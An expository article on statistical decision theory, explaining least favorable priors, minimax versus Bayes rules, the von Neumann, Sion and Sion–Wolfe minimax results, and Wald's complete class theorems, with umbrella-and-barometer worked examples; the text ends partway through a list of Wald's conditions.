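# Least favorable distributions and when robust learning coincides with Bayes-optimal learning

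## The decision problem and its basic terms

Statistical decision theory is the study of how to choose an action when the consequences depend on facts the chooser does not know. The statistician Abraham Wald built most of it between 1939 and his death in 1950, and his work uses two ways of ranking methods for making such choices. Under the Bayesian criterion, the best method is the one with the smallest average loss when the possible facts are weighted by probabilities. Under the minimax criterion, which uses no weights, it is the one whose worst case is least bad. In a large class of problems, the minimax method is also the best Bayesian method for one particular set of weights, which statisticians call the least favorable prior. Later researchers found the same correspondence in robust statistics, information theory and the training of machine-learning models.

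### Rules, risks and priors

The theory treats a decision as a game between two players. A decision maker picks a rule for acting, and "Nature" picks the truth, or *state*, written $\theta$. Wald conceded that one can hardly attribute wishes to Nature, but thought it reasonable to behave "as if Nature wanted to maximize the risk" (quoted in Giocoli, 2011, *From Wald to Savage*). Treating the problem this way lets statisticians use the mathematics of games. In *Statistical Decision Functions*, Wald (1949) proved theorems about two-person games in which one player's loss is the other's gain, then applied them to statistics.

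Leonard Savage, who reviewed Wald's 1950 book, explained the set-up with someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella. With numbers invented for illustration, a commuter's losses might be these:

| | Dry | Rain |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the umbrella | 0 | 3 |
| Carry the umbrella | 1 | 0 |

Each column contains a zero because Savage measured loss as the shortfall from the best action in that column's state, a quantity now usually called regret.

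The *loss* from action $a$ in state $\theta$ is the number $L(\theta,a)$. Often the decision maker sees some data $X$ before acting (a barometer reading, say), and the distribution of $X$ depends on the state. What she chooses is then a *rule* $\delta$, which assigns an action to everything she might see. The *risk* of a rule is its expected loss when a given state is the true one:

$$R(\theta,\delta)=\mathbb{E}_\theta[L(\theta,\delta(X))].$$

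A rule has one risk for each state. Often one rule has lower risk when it rains and another has lower risk when it stays dry, so the decision maker needs a way to rank rules based on their risks across all states.

One way is to average. A *prior* $\pi$ is a probability distribution over states, and the average risk of a rule under it is

$$r(\pi,\delta)=\int R(\theta,\delta)\,d\pi(\theta).$$

A *Bayes rule* against $\pi$ minimizes that average, $\delta_\pi\in\arg\min_\delta r(\pi,\delta)$. (The phrase also names the formula for updating probabilities, which is a different thing.) The *Bayes risk* of $\pi$ is the average that such a rule attains:

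$$r(\pi)=\min_\delta r(\pi,\delta).$$

The other way is to look only at the largest risk. A *minimax rule* makes it as small as possible:

$$\delta^*\in\arg\min_\delta\,\max_\theta R(\theta,\delta).$$

Either kind of rule may be *randomized*. In that case $\delta(x)$ is a probability distribution over actions, and the loss is the average $L(\theta,\delta(x))=\sum_a\delta(a\mid x)\,L(\theta,a)$. Finally, a *least favorable prior* is one with the largest Bayes risk:

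$$\pi^*\in\arg\max_\pi r(\pi).$$

(Where no rule or prior attains the extreme value, read infimum for minimum and supremum for maximum.)

Suppose the commuter has no data and puts the chance of rain at $p$. Leaving the umbrella has an expected loss of $3p$ and carrying it has an expected loss of $1-p$, so carrying is the Bayes rule once $p$ exceeds 1/4. The Bayes risk is the smaller of the two expected losses, and it peaks at $p=1/4$, where both equal 3/4. The least favorable prior is the one that maximizes the Bayes risk, so it gives rain a chance of 1/4. Certain rain and certain dryness are the most favorable priors, because under either one she can choose the right action and lose nothing.

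### Who moves first

Kempthorne's lecture notes *Minimax Procedures* (2016) distinguish two orders of play. The outcome is the max-min value if Nature commits first and the decision maker replies, and the min-max value if the order is reversed. In the umbrella table, suppose the commuter cannot randomize. A commuter who knows the weather before choosing loses nothing, so max-min is 0. One who commits first can lose up to 3 by leaving the umbrella and up to 1 by carrying it, so min-max is 1.

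The order of these two numbers can never reverse, and the table shows why. Take any column and any row. The smallest entry in the column is no larger than the entry where the two cross, and that entry is no larger than the largest in the row. This is true in particular of the column with the largest minimum and the row with the smallest maximum. The dry column and the "carry" row, for instance, cross at 1, which gives $0\le 1\le 1$. The same argument works when priors replace columns and rules replace rows:

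$$\max_\pi\min_\delta r(\pi,\delta)\;\le\;\min_\delta\max_\pi r(\pi,\delta).$$

The left side is the Bayes risk of the least favorable prior. The right side is the minimax risk, because an average of risks cannot exceed the largest of them, and a prior that puts all its weight on the worst state attains the largest. The difference between the two sides is the *duality gap*.

Randomizing can shrink the gap. If Nature may use a prior, the left side rises from 0 to 3/4. If the commuter may randomize too, she can carry the umbrella with probability 3/4, which makes her expected loss 3/4 whatever the weather, and the right side falls from 1 to 3/4. The two sides are now equal. Mathematicians began to work out the conditions under which this happens in 1928. The players' choices now form a *saddle point*, a pair from which neither player can gain by changing alone. *Game theory, maximum entropy,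 minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory* (Grünwald and Dawid, 2004) proves that at any saddle point the decision maker's choice is Bayes against Nature's, and Nature's choice has the largest Bayes risk of any prior available to Nature.

The converse does not hold. A rule can be Bayes against the least favorable prior without being minimax, so knowing that prior may not be enough to choose a rule. When the chance of rain is one in four, leaving the umbrella, carrying it and every lottery between the two have the same expected loss, 3/4, so all of them are Bayes rules. Only the lottery that carries it with probability 3/4 is minimax. Grünwald and Dawid give a similar example in which someone must guess a binary outcome and loses 1 for a wrong guess. The least favorable distribution is fifty-fifty, and every way of guessing is Bayes against it, but only guessing by a fair coin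 toss is minimax.

### Three things called "least favorable"

Some authors instead define "least favorable" relative to a single rule. Kempthorne calls a prior "least favorable to" $\delta$ when it maximizes the average risk of $\delta$, and the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Least-favourable distribution* starts from a similar definition. A clearer name for such a prior is the rule's *worst-case distribution*. The worst-case distribution is certain rain for "leave the umbrella" and certain dryness for "carry", and neither is the least favorable prior. *Bayesimax Theory* (2025) builds the saddle point into a stricter definition, under which $\pi$ is least favorable only if some Bayes rule against it has risk no greater than $r(\pi)$ in every state.

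In robust statistics and machine learning, the term usually means one distribution of the data. The decision maker assumes that an outcome $X$ follows some distribution $P$ in an *ambiguity set* $\Gamma$, but doesn't know which one. The least favorable distribution is the member of $\Gamma$ with the largest Bayes risk, $\max_{P\in\Gamma}\min_a \mathbb{E}_P[L(X,a)]$. Under squared-error loss, the best guess at $X$ is its mean and the Bayes risk is its variance, so the least favorable distribution is the one with the largest variance. Other cases are less intuitive. If the commuter knows only that the chance of rain is between 0.4 and 0.7, her best action throughout that range is to carry the umbrella, which causes a loss only on dry days. The least favorable distribution is therefore the one with the lowest chance of rain, 0.4.

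Hypothesis testing needs a pair. A test must decide whether the data came from a distribution in one set $\mathcal P_0$ or from one in another set $\mathcal P_1$, and Fauß, Zoubir and Poor (2021), in *Minimax Robust Detection*, stress that this makes several distributions uncertain at once, where much of robust statistics has only one. A least favorable pair $(Q_0,Q_1)$ consists of the two members, one from each set, that are hardest to tell apart. The criterion they take from Peter Huber's work of 1965 makes this exact. Write $q_0$ and $q_1$ for the densities of the pair. A test that decides for $\mathcal P_1$ when the ratio $q_1/q_0$ exceeds a threshold $\lambda$ must make its false alarms most often under $Q_0$ and its misses most often under $Q_1$:

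$$Q_0\!\left[\tfrac{q_1}{q_0}>\lambda\right]\ge P_0\!\left[\tfrac{q_1}{q_0}>\lambda\right],\qquad Q_1\!\left[\tfrac{q_1}{q_0}\le\lambda\right]\ge P_1\!\left[\tfrac{q_1}{q_0}\le\lambda\right]$$

for every $P_0$ in $\mathcal P_0$, every $P_1$ in $\mathcal P_1$ and every $\lambda\ge 0$. Suppose a coin lands heads with probability between 0.4 and 0.5 under one hypothesis and between 0.6 and 0.8 under the other. The pair is then 0.5 and 0.6.

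Any prior probabilities for the two hypotheses enter through the threshold, not through this pair. The Bayes test sets $\lambda$ to the prior odds of $\mathcal P_0$ against $\mathcal P_1$, and the same pair works for every threshold and every sample size. This is a strong requirement, and *From Asymptotic to Finite-Sample Minimax Robust Hypothesis Testing* (2026) notes that minimax robust tests do not always exist, for instance when the sets are defined by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a common measure of how far apart two distributions are.

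### When a prior over distributions collapses into one distribution

A least favorable prior and a least favorable data distribution can be the same thing in two notations. Let the unknown state be the distribution of the weather itself. The commuter is either in a wet spell, when it rains with probability 0.8 each day independently, or in a dry spell, when the probability is 0.1, and she gives each spell probability one half. For tomorrow's umbrella, all of this boils down to one number, a 0.45 chance of rain. The reason is that expected loss is linear in the distribution:

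$$L\big((1-w)P_0+wP_1,\;a\big)=(1-w)\,L(P_0,a)+w\,L(P_1,a),$$

where $L(P,a)$ is the expected loss of action $a$ when the outcome follows $P$. Grünwald and Dawid prove it by imagining a two-stage draw. Chance picks a distribution, then the outcome comes from that distribution, and the outcome considered alone follows the mixture. They therefore drop random choices by Nature altogether whenever the ambiguity set is *convex*, meaning that it contains every mixture of its members.

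Without convexity, the mixture can fall outside the set, and the two notions can then differ. If "wet spell" and "dry spell" are the only distributions allowed, the larger Bayes risk is 0.3, for the dry spell. A prior that gives the wet spell probability 3/14 produces a mixture with a one-in-four chance of rain and a Bayes risk of 0.75.

The collapse also depends on what the decision maker observes. Suppose the two spells again have even odds and the commuter knows whether it rained yesterday. After a wet day, the wet spell has probability 8/9 and the chance of rain tomorrow is about 0.72. After a dry day, the chance of rain is about 0.23, which is below her cut-off of 1/4, so she should leave the umbrella at home. If she had replaced her prior with an independent 0.45 chance of rain each day, she would have carried the umbrella in both cases, and her average loss would have been 0.55 instead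 of 0.50. A mixture of independent sequences is not an independent sequence, because early observations give evidence about which component generated them, and a one-day average discards that information.

She could average over two-day histories instead of single days, and that mixture would keep the information. But even a mixture over everything observable is not enough when the loss depends directly on the state, as it does when the task is to estimate $\theta$. She then needs to know how the state relates to the data, so she cannot replace the prior with a mixture.

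The collapse can still happen when data are observed. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics describes Wald's method for testing a hypothesis that comprises many distributions $P_\theta$ against one fixed alternative. The method replaces them with a single distribution by averaging their densities over a prior, $f_\pi(x)=\int p_\theta(x)\,d\pi(\theta)$, where $x$ is the whole sample. This loses nothing, because a false rejection is equally bad whichever $\theta$ was true. The least favorable prior is the one whose mixture is nearest the alternative, so that the best test between the two has the lowest power, meaning the lowest chance of detecting the alternative when it is true.

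### What "a disguised choice of prior" could mean

A minimax rule can also be the Bayes rule for some prior. Statisticians have argued since Wald's time about whether a person who adopts such a rule has implicitly chosen that prior. The question has at least three readings that are easy to confuse.

The weakest concerns *representation*, meaning that the chosen rule is Bayes against some prior $\pi^*$. This is a mathematical claim about the rule and doesn't require anyone to believe $\pi^*$. *Bayesimax Theory* proves that whenever a least favorable prior exists in the paper's strict sense, every minimax rule is Bayes against it. *When is statistical evidence strong enough?* (2026), a paper on valuing data collection, derives such priors from the minimax problem itself, so no one has to specify a distribution for the unknown quantity.

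A second reading is that the chooser *believes* the states have the probabilities in $\pi^*$. On this reading, the commuter who carries her umbrella three days in four thinks there is a 25% chance of rain. Wald kept belief separate from representation. In 1939 he introduced a hypothetical prior because it helped him deduce theorems, and in 1950 he wrote, in a passage Giocoli reproduces, that he used priors "merely as mathematical tools" and did not postulate that they exist.

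The third is *commitment*, which requires the chooser, whatever she believes, to act as if $\pi^*$ were right in other decisions about the same states. The commuter would have to buy a ticket paying 1 unit in case of rain whenever its price is below 0.25, and sell it whenever the price is above 0.25. Commitment can also apply within a single problem, after the data arrive. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (Lim and Park, 2026) shows that a minimax rule's action is optimal under $\pi^*$ updated on the observed data, except for data that $\pi^*$ gives probability zero. The paper adds that the updated prior need not describe what the decision maker then believes or prefers. An ordinary Bayesian uses one prior for every problem, whereas $\pi^*$ depends on the criterion (loss or regret, for example) and on which rules are available.

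## Minimax theorems, 1928 to 1958

In the umbrella game, the max-min and min-max values became equal once both players could randomize. John von Neumann proved that this happens in every two-player game where each player has finitely many choices and one player's loss is the other's gain. He presented the theorem in Göttingen in December 1926 and published it in 1928. Statistical problems often have infinitely many states or actions, and then the two values can differ even when both players randomize. Over the next thirty years, mathematicians worked out conditions that guarantee the values are equal in such problems.

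### Von Neumann's theorem

Von Neumann wanted one theory for chess, bridge and roulette. Kjeldsen (2001), in *John von Neumann's Conception of the Minimax Theorem*, traces how he simplified such games. He defined a strategy as a complete plan for every situation a player might meet, which reduces a long game to a single choice by each player, made without knowing the other's. A statistician's rule is a strategy in this sense because it specifies an action for every dataset she might see. Von Neumann then let each player draw a strategy at random, with probabilities the player chose.

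Let $L$ be a table of losses with a row for each action and a column for each state. If the decision maker picks rows with probabilities $x$ and Nature picks columns with probabilities $y$, the expected loss is $x^\top L\,y$, and the theorem is

$$\max_y\min_x x^\top L\,y=\min_x\max_y x^\top L\,y.$$

The common number is the *value* of the game. Here is a small example, adapted from *Non-Strictly Determined Zero-Sum Games and Mixed Strategies*:

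| | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Action 2 | 2 | 4 |

Without randomization, max-min is 2 and min-max is 3. If the decision maker takes action 1 with probability $x$, her expected loss is $3x+2(1-x)=2+x$ in state A and $x+4(1-x)=4-3x$ in state B. The larger of the two is smallest where they are equal, at $x=1/2$, and both are then 2.5. If Nature picks state A with probability $y$, the expected loss is $1+2y$ for action 1 and $4-2y$ for action 2. The smaller of these is largest at $y=3/4$, where both are again 2.5. The least favorable prior therefore puts three quarters of its weight on state A, even though the largest loss in the table is in state B.

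A geometric proof shows where the prior comes from in general. Plot each rule as a point whose coordinates are its risks in the various states. These points form a convex set $S$, because randomizing between two rules gives a point on the line between theirs. Let $V$ be the min-max value. No rule has a risk below $V$ in every state, so $S$ does not meet the region $Q$ in which every coordinate is below $V$. Since $Q$ is convex too, some flat surface separates it from $S$. That is, there are weights $w$, not all zero, and a number $c$ such that

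$$w\cdot z\le c\ \text{ for } z\in Q,\qquad w\cdot s\ge c\ \text{ for } s\in S.$$

No weight can be negative, because the coordinates of points in $Q$ run down to minus infinity and a negative weight would push $w\cdot z$ above $c$. Dividing the weights by their sum therefore gives a prior. Points of $Q$ come arbitrarily close to $(V,\dots,V)$, so $c\ge V$ after $c$ is divided by the same sum, and every rule has an average risk of at least $V$ under this prior. Max-min is then at least $V$, and it can never exceed min-max, so the two are equal.

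In the example, $S$ is the segment from $(3,1)$ to $(2,4)$, and $Q$ is the region where both coordinates are below 2.5. The line $\tfrac34a+\tfrac14b=2.5$ separates them, and its coefficients are the least favorable prior.

*Zero-Sum Games and Linear Programming Duality* (von Stengel, 2022) sets out a shorter proof using linear programming, the optimization of a linear quantity under linear constraints. The decision maker minimizes a number $v$ subject to one constraint per state, here $3x_1+2x_2\le v$ and $x_1+4x_2\le v$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are probabilities. Nature maximizes a number $u$ subject to one constraint per action. Each problem is the other's "dual", and a general theorem about such pairs guarantees that their optimal values are equal. When George Dantzig described his early ideas on linear programming to von Neumann in October 1947, von Neumann replied with a lecture on this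 duality and conjectured that it was equivalent to his own minimax theorem. Deriving duality from the minimax theorem turned out to be harder than the conjecture suggests. Dantzig's published derivation needs an extra assumption, and von Stengel shows that this assumption is strong enough to prove duality without using games.

Von Neumann used none of this in 1928. According to Kjeldsen, he first noted a connection with linear inequalities in a 1937 paper on economic growth. His original proof was long and difficult, but it covered some payoffs that are not linear in the players' probabilities.

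### Sion's theorem

Later authors extended the result in two directions, using two kinds of argument. One group separated convex sets, much as in the proof above, and the other used fixed-point theorems. Sion (1958), in *On General Minimax Theorems*, brought their results together. Let the decision maker choose $x$ from $X$ and Nature choose $y$ from $Y$, with loss $f(x,y)$. The theorem has three conditions:

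- $X$ and $Y$ are convex subsets of linear topological spaces (vector spaces with a suitable notion of convergence), and at least one of them is compact.
- For every $y$ and every number $c$, the set $\{x: f(x,y)\le c\}$ is convex and closed.
- For every $x$ and every number $c$, the set $\{y: f(x,y)\ge c\}$ is convex and closed.

Under these conditions,

$$\sup_y\inf_x f(x,y)=\inf_x\sup_y f(x,y).$$

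In finitely many dimensions, "compact" means closed and bounded. A loss is *quasiconvex* in $x$ if the sets $\{x: f(x,y)\le c\}$ are all convex, and *lower semicontinuous* in $x$ if they are all closed. A lower semicontinuous loss may drop suddenly at a point but may not jump up there. The last condition makes the loss *quasiconcave* and *upper semicontinuous* in $y$.

The convexity requirements are met automatically when both players can randomize, because the average risk $r(\pi,\delta)$ is linear in the prior and in the randomized rule. Only compactness and semicontinuity remain to be checked. With this linearity, a theorem of Hellmuth Kneser and Ky Fan, which Sion also derives, requires semicontinuity only in the strategy of the player whose strategy set is compact. A problem with finitely many states therefore has a value whenever all the risks are finite, however many actions there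 are, because the set of priors is compact and the average risk is continuous in the prior.

### Games that break one condition

In the simplest case where max-min and min-max differ, a choice set is not convex. In matching pennies, Nature places a coin heads or tails up and the decision maker guesses which, losing 1 if she is wrong. If neither player may randomize, each has only two choices, which do not form a convex set. Whoever moves second wins, so the loss is 0 when Nature moves first (max-min) and 1 when the decision maker moves first (min-max).

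Max-min and min-max can differ even when both choice sets are convex, if the loss has the wrong shape. Suppose Nature picks a number $y$ between 0 and 1, the decision maker guesses a number $x$ in the same range, and the loss is $(x-y)^2$. Max-min is 0, since she can copy a number she has seen. Min-max is 1/4, which she gets by guessing 1/2. The loss is convex in $x$, as Sion requires, but it is not quasiconcave in $y$, because the numbers far from her guess lie in two separate intervals, one on each side. Letting Nature randomize raises max-min to 1/4, since a fair coin toss between 0 and 1 gives every guess an expected loss of at least 1/4. If the loss is $1-(x-y)^2$ instead, the decision maker wants to be far from Nature's number. Quasiconvexity in $x$ then fails, and max-min is 3/4 while min-max is 1. Machine-learning losses that are not convex in a model's parameters can fail in the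 same way.

Sion gave his own counterexample to show that semicontinuity is needed. The decision maker again picks $x$ and Nature picks $y$, both between 0 and 1. The loss is 0 if $y<1/2$ and $x=0$, or if $y\ge1/2$ and $x=1$, and it is 1 otherwise. The decision maker is guessing which half of the interval contains $y$, so the game is effectively matching pennies, with values 0 and 1. Every convexity requirement holds, because only one $x$ is right for a given $y$, and the values of $y$ for which a given $x$ is wrong form an interval. Semicontinuity fails only because $x=1$ is wrong for $y$ *strictly* below 1/2, and that set is not closed.

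Randomizing would give Sion's game a value of 1/2, but it does not help in the "larger number game", where the choices are unbounded. Each player names a positive integer, and the decision maker loses 1 unless hers is larger. Whatever lottery Nature commits to, she can name an integer that exceeds Nature's with probability as close to 1 as she likes, so max-min is 0. By the same argument, min-max is 1. The expected loss is linear and continuous in each player's lottery, but neither set of lotteries is compact. *The minimax property in infinite two-person win-lose games* (Holzman, 2023) covers games, finite or infinite, in which each outcome is a win for one side. It proves that such a game keeps a value under every restriction of the players' choices exactly when no restriction turns it into a copy of the larger number game. In statistics, compactness typically fails because a parameter,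 such as the mean of a normal distribution, has no bounds.

A game with a discontinuous loss may have no value, even if the choices are bounded and both players can randomize. *Finite Approximations of the Sion–Wolfe Game* (Aspect and Ewerhart, 2026) returns to an example that Sion and Philip Wolfe published in 1957. Nature picks $s$ and the decision maker picks $t$, both between 0 and 1. Her loss is −1 if $t$ is above $s$ by less than 1/2, 0 if $t=s$ or $t=s+1/2$, and 1 otherwise. Nature can guarantee that her expected loss is at least 1/3 by choosing 0, 1/2 and 1 with equal probability. She can guarantee that it is at most 3/7 by choosing 1/4, 1/2 and 1 with probabilities 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7. Neither player can guarantee anything better, so the game has no value.

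Here Sion's compactness and semicontinuity conditions conflict. The lotteries over the interval form a compact set if two lotteries count as close whenever they give every continuous function similar averages. But then a lottery that always yields a number just below 1/2 is close to one that always yields 1/2, even though their losses can be far apart, so semicontinuity fails. A stricter notion of closeness would restore semicontinuity, but the set would no longer be compact.

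One way to compute an answer is to replace the interval with a fine grid. The grid game has a value by von Neumann's theorem, but Aspect and Ewerhart found that this value can be misleading. If the grid divides the interval into an even number of steps (at least four), the value is 2/5 however fine the grid is. If the number of steps is odd, no two grid points are exactly 1/2 apart, so one must decide how to handle the rule for $t=s+1/2$. Four reasonable treatments give values of 1/3, 2/5, 3/7 and 1/2, and 1/2 does not lie between the two values of the original game. Jean Ville had shown before the war that grids do not cause this problem when the payoff is continuous.

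### Equal values and optimal choices

In the Sion–Wolfe game both players have optimal lotteries, yet the two values differ. The values can also be equal when one player has no optimal strategy. Suppose the commuter knows that the chance of rain is strictly above 0.4 and at most 0.7. She should carry the umbrella, and her expected loss can come arbitrarily close to 0.6 but never reach it. Both values are 0.6, but no distribution in the set has a Bayes risk that high, so none is least favorable. A minimax rule can also fail to exist. If there is an action for every positive integer $n$, and action $n$ has loss $1/n$ in every state, the value is 0 and no action attains it.

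Under Sion's conditions, a player whose strategy set is compact has an optimal strategy. For the player choosing $x$, the choices whose worst-case loss is at most $c$ form the intersection of the closed sets $\{x:f(x,y)\le c\}$ over all $y$, which is also closed. The worst-case loss is therefore lower semicontinuous and reaches its minimum when $X$ is compact. The same reasoning gives Nature an optimal strategy when $Y$ is compact. Grünwald and Dawid show that, with finitely many outcomes and bounded losses, a closed convex ambiguity set always contains a least favorable distribution and the game has a value. To guarantee a minimax rule as well, they require the set of attainable risk points (the set $S$ of the geometric proof) to be closed, which it always is when there are finitely many actions.

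### The saddle-point theorem

Minimax theorems are useful here because they help to establish that a saddle point exists. At a saddle point the worst-case rule and the Bayes rule coincide, and the proof takes only a few lines. Let $\pi^*$ be a prior and $\delta^*$ a rule such that

$$r(\pi,\delta^*)\;\le\; r(\pi^*,\delta^*)\;\le\; r(\pi^*,\delta)$$

for every allowed prior $\pi$ and every rule $\delta$, and let the number in the middle be $V$, assumed finite. Grünwald and Dawid prove the following, in slightly different notation.

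**$\delta^*$ is a Bayes rule against $\pi^*$.** This is the right-hand inequality, and it makes the Bayes risk $r(\pi^*)$ equal to $V$.

**$\pi^*$ is least favorable.** The Bayes risk of any other prior $\pi$ is at most what $\delta^*$ attains against it, so $r(\pi)\le r(\pi,\delta^*)\le V=r(\pi^*)$.

$\delta^*$ is minimax because its worst-case risk is exactly $V$, while any other rule $\delta$ has worst-case risk at least $r(\pi^*,\delta)\ge V$.

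The argument doesn't assume convexity, compactness or continuity. Those conditions are used only to show that a saddle point exists, and a statistician who can guess a pair and check the two inequalities doesn't need them. The argument also works if a distribution $P$ from an ambiguity set replaces the prior.

There is also a converse. Suppose the two values are equal, $\pi^*$ is any least favorable prior and $\delta^*$ is any minimax rule. Then

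$$V=r(\pi^*)\le r(\pi^*,\delta^*)\le\max_\pi r(\pi,\delta^*)=V,$$

so the pair is a saddle point. Every minimax rule is thus Bayes against every least favorable prior. If Nature can also put all its weight on any single state, the risk of $\delta^*$ never exceeds $V$. Its average under $\pi^*$ is $V$, so with finitely many states its risk must equal $V$ in every state to which $\pi^*$ gives positive probability.

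### Two mistakes, in matching pennies

The converses of these implications can fail, as matching pennies with randomizing allowed shows. In that game, the least favorable distribution is fifty-fifty, and the minimax rule is to guess by tossing a fair coin.

A Bayes rule against the least favorable distribution need not be minimax. Always guessing heads ties with every other way of guessing a fifty-fifty coin, but its worst-case loss is 1, twice that of the minimax rule. This problem disappears if the loss function allows only one best response. Suppose the decision maker instead announces a probability $q$ of heads and loses $(1-q)^2$ if the coin shows heads and $q^2$ if it shows tails. The least favorable distribution is still fifty-fifty, but the only Bayes response to it is $q=1/2$, which is minimax. When there are ties, one has to check that the chosen rule's largest risk is no greater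 than its average risk under the least favorable prior.

The other mistake is to assume that any distribution on which the minimax rule does worst is least favorable. A least favorable distribution is always a worst case for the minimax rule, by the left-hand inequality of the saddle point, but a worst case is least favorable only if the rule is also Bayes against it. For example, guessing heads or tails with equal probability has an expected loss of 1/2 whatever the chance of heads, so every distribution is a worst case for it. That includes certain heads, which is not least favorable because a decision maker who knew the distribution would lose nothing. Knowing where a cautious person's rule does badly is therefore not enough to recover the prior that would justify it.

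### A quantum example

In *Robust multi-hypothesis quantum-state discrimination under unknown common unitary perturbations*, Fujiki and Tanaka (2026) use Sion's theorem to turn a robust measurement into a Bayes one. A device prepares one of several known quantum states, and an observer chooses a measurement to identify it. An unknown disturbance, such as phase drift in an optical link, changes all the candidate states in the same way. The observer knows how often the device prepares each state but not how large the disturbance is, so Nature's prior is over disturbances. The risk of a measurement is the probability that it gives the wrong state.

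Sion's conditions are easy to verify in this case. Tossing a coin to choose between two measurements is itself a measurement, so the set of measurements is convex, and it is compact because the quantum system is finite-dimensional. The average error probability is linear in the measurement and in the prior. If the disturbance can take only finitely many values, the priors also form a compact convex set. Any minimax measurement is therefore Bayes-optimal for the least favorable prior.

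This makes the robust problem easier to solve. For a fixed prior, the observer can average each candidate state over the disturbances and then solve the ordinary problem of telling the averaged states apart. Fujiki and Tanaka find the least favorable prior with a semidefinite program, an extension of linear programming to matrices. In numerical examples with two and three candidate states, the resulting measurement had a lower worst-case error probability than both a measurement designed for a single reference disturbance and the Bayes measurement for a uniform prior. Because several measurements can be Bayes-optimal for the least favorable prior, they also require the measurement's largest error probability to equal its average under that prior. Their computation uses a grid of disturbances, but the error probability varies continuously with the disturbance, so it has none of the jumps that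 spoil grid approximations of the Sion–Wolfe game.

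## Wald's complete class theorems and the admissibility of minimax rules

The saddle-point theorem shows when a minimax rule is also a Bayes rule. Wald proved more broadly that, in a large class of problems, every admissible rule is Bayes against some prior, whether or not it is minimax.

To decide which rules are worth considering, Wald compared their risks state by state. One rule *dominates* another if its risk is no larger in any state and smaller in at least one. A rule is *admissible* if no other rule dominates it. A class of rules is *complete* if, for every rule outside it, some rule inside dominates that rule. It is *essentially complete* if, for every rule outside it, there is a rule inside whose risk is no larger in any state. Someone who cares only about risk can therefore ignore the rules outside a complete class.

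Wald had most of these ideas by 1939. *Abraham Wald* (Schneeweiss, 2005) describes his paper of that year, which gave a common approach to estimation and hypothesis testing based on loss and risk. It already contained Bayes solutions, minimax solutions and admissibility, though not always under those names. In 1947 Wald proved complete class theorems for problems in which the set of states is compact, and then tried to weaken the assumptions. In his 1949 paper, he noted that even the normal distributions with unit variance fail the compactness condition. He thought that one could often bound the mean in practice, but wanted a theory that did not need such bounds. He also dropped the assumption that loss varies continuously with the state. That assumption excludes the simplest loss for a hypothesis test, which is 0 for a correct decision and 1 for a wrong one.

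### The risk set with two states

Suppose the commuter now owns a barometer. Its reading is low with probability 0.8 if rain is coming and 0.2 if the day will be dry. As before, carrying the umbrella on a dry day costs 1 and leaving it at home on a wet day costs 3. Without randomizing, she has four rules:

| Rule | Risk if dry | Risk if rain |
|---|---|---|
| Never carry | 0 | 3 |
| Carry if the reading is low | 0.2 | 0.6 |
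| Always carry | 1 | 0 |
| Carry if the reading is high | 0.8 | 2.4 |

Each rule is a point on a graph, with its dry risk on the horizontal axis and its rain risk on the vertical axis. Randomizing between the four rules gives every point in the quadrilateral that has them as corners. Better rules lie lower and further left, so "carry if low" dominates "carry if high". The admissible rules form the lower-left boundary, which runs from "never carry" to "carry if low" and on to "always carry".

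Now take any point on that boundary. The separation argument from the geometric proof of von Neumann's theorem works here too, so a straight line divides the risk set from the region below and to the left of the point. The line has the equation

$$(1-p)\,x+p\,y=c,$$

where $x$ is the dry risk, $y$ is the rain risk and $p$ is between 0 and 1. The left side is the average risk when the chance of rain is $p$. Every attainable point lies on the line or above it, so the chosen rule has the smallest average risk and is Bayes against $p$. The slope of the line is $-(1-p)/p$, which is minus the prior odds of dry weather against rain.

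At "carry if low", the line can have any slope between −12 and −3/4, the slopes of the two adjoining edges. These slopes correspond to a prior chance of rain between 1/13 and 4/7. Updating the prior gives the same range. The commuter should carry the umbrella when the chance of rain exceeds 1/4, and for priors in this range the chance is above 1/4 after a low reading and below 1/4 after a high one.

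The minimax rule is at $(3/7,3/7)$, where the boundary crosses the diagonal $x=y$ on the edge between "carry if low" and "always carry". Under this rule, the commuter always carries the umbrella after a low reading and carries it with probability 2/7 after a high reading. The edge has slope −3/4, so the least favorable chance of rain is 4/7.

### What the supporting prior tells us

Rules and priors don't match one to one. "Carry if low" is Bayes against a range of priors, so an observer who sees the commuter use it can't tell which one she holds, if any. Several rules can also be Bayes against the same prior, so, as in the earlier umbrella game, knowing the least favorable prior is not enough to identify the minimax rule.

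The theorem also gives no reason to prefer minimax rules to other admissible ones. For example, never carrying the umbrella is Bayes against any prior that puts the chance of rain below 1/13. The commuter can use the theorem to discard "carry if high", but not to choose the point on the diagonal over any other point on the boundary.

The prior also does not have to be believable. The least favorable chance of rain was 1/4 before the commuter owned a barometer and is 4/7 now that she has one, even though owning a barometer she has not yet read gives her no evidence about the weather.

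Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, drew a stronger conclusion from the analysis of admissibility. He presented statistics based on personal probabilities as a natural late development of the ideas of Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, who had built the standard theory of hypothesis tests. He wrote that one consequence was the likelihood principle, which holds that data matter only through the probability each state gave to what was observed. A minimax rule can violate this principle because its supporting prior also depends on readings that might have occurred but did not. Savage acknowledged that his views were controversial and that his wording was "not meant with mathematical finality".

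### From finitely many states to compact problems

With more than two states, a flat surface replaces the line. *Bayes with No Shame* (Polson and Zantedeschi, 2026) gives a modern version of the proof that every admissible rule is Bayes against some prior when there are finitely many states and all risks are finite.

For the Bayes rules to form a complete class, every inadmissible rule must also have an admissible rule that dominates it. This can fail if the risk set does not contain its lower boundary. For example, if action $n$ has loss $1/n$ in every state, each action is worse than the next, so none is admissible. This cannot happen if the set of rules is compact and their risks are lower semicontinuous.

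The converse, that Bayes rules are admissible, requires a prior that gives every state positive probability. Under such a prior, a dominating rule would have a lower average risk, so the original rule would not be Bayes. But some admissible rules are not Bayes under any such prior. Suppose the attainable risk pairs fill a disc of radius 1 centered at $(1,1)$. The leftmost point, $(0,1)$, is admissible because no other point has a first coordinate as low as 0. The only supporting line at that point is vertical, so the rule is Bayes only under the prior that gives the second state probability zero. This can't happen when the risk set is a polygon like the commuter's.

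With infinitely many states, the separation argument needs extra conditions. Duanmu and Roy (2016), in *On Extended Admissible Procedures and Their Nonstandard Bayes Risk*, review the theorems that supply them. One of Wald's results from 1947 assumes that

- the states form a compact subset of a Euclidean space;
- the density of the data is continuous in the data and the state jointly;
- the loss is continuous in the state, and the set of actions is compact;
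- each prior has only one Bayes rule.

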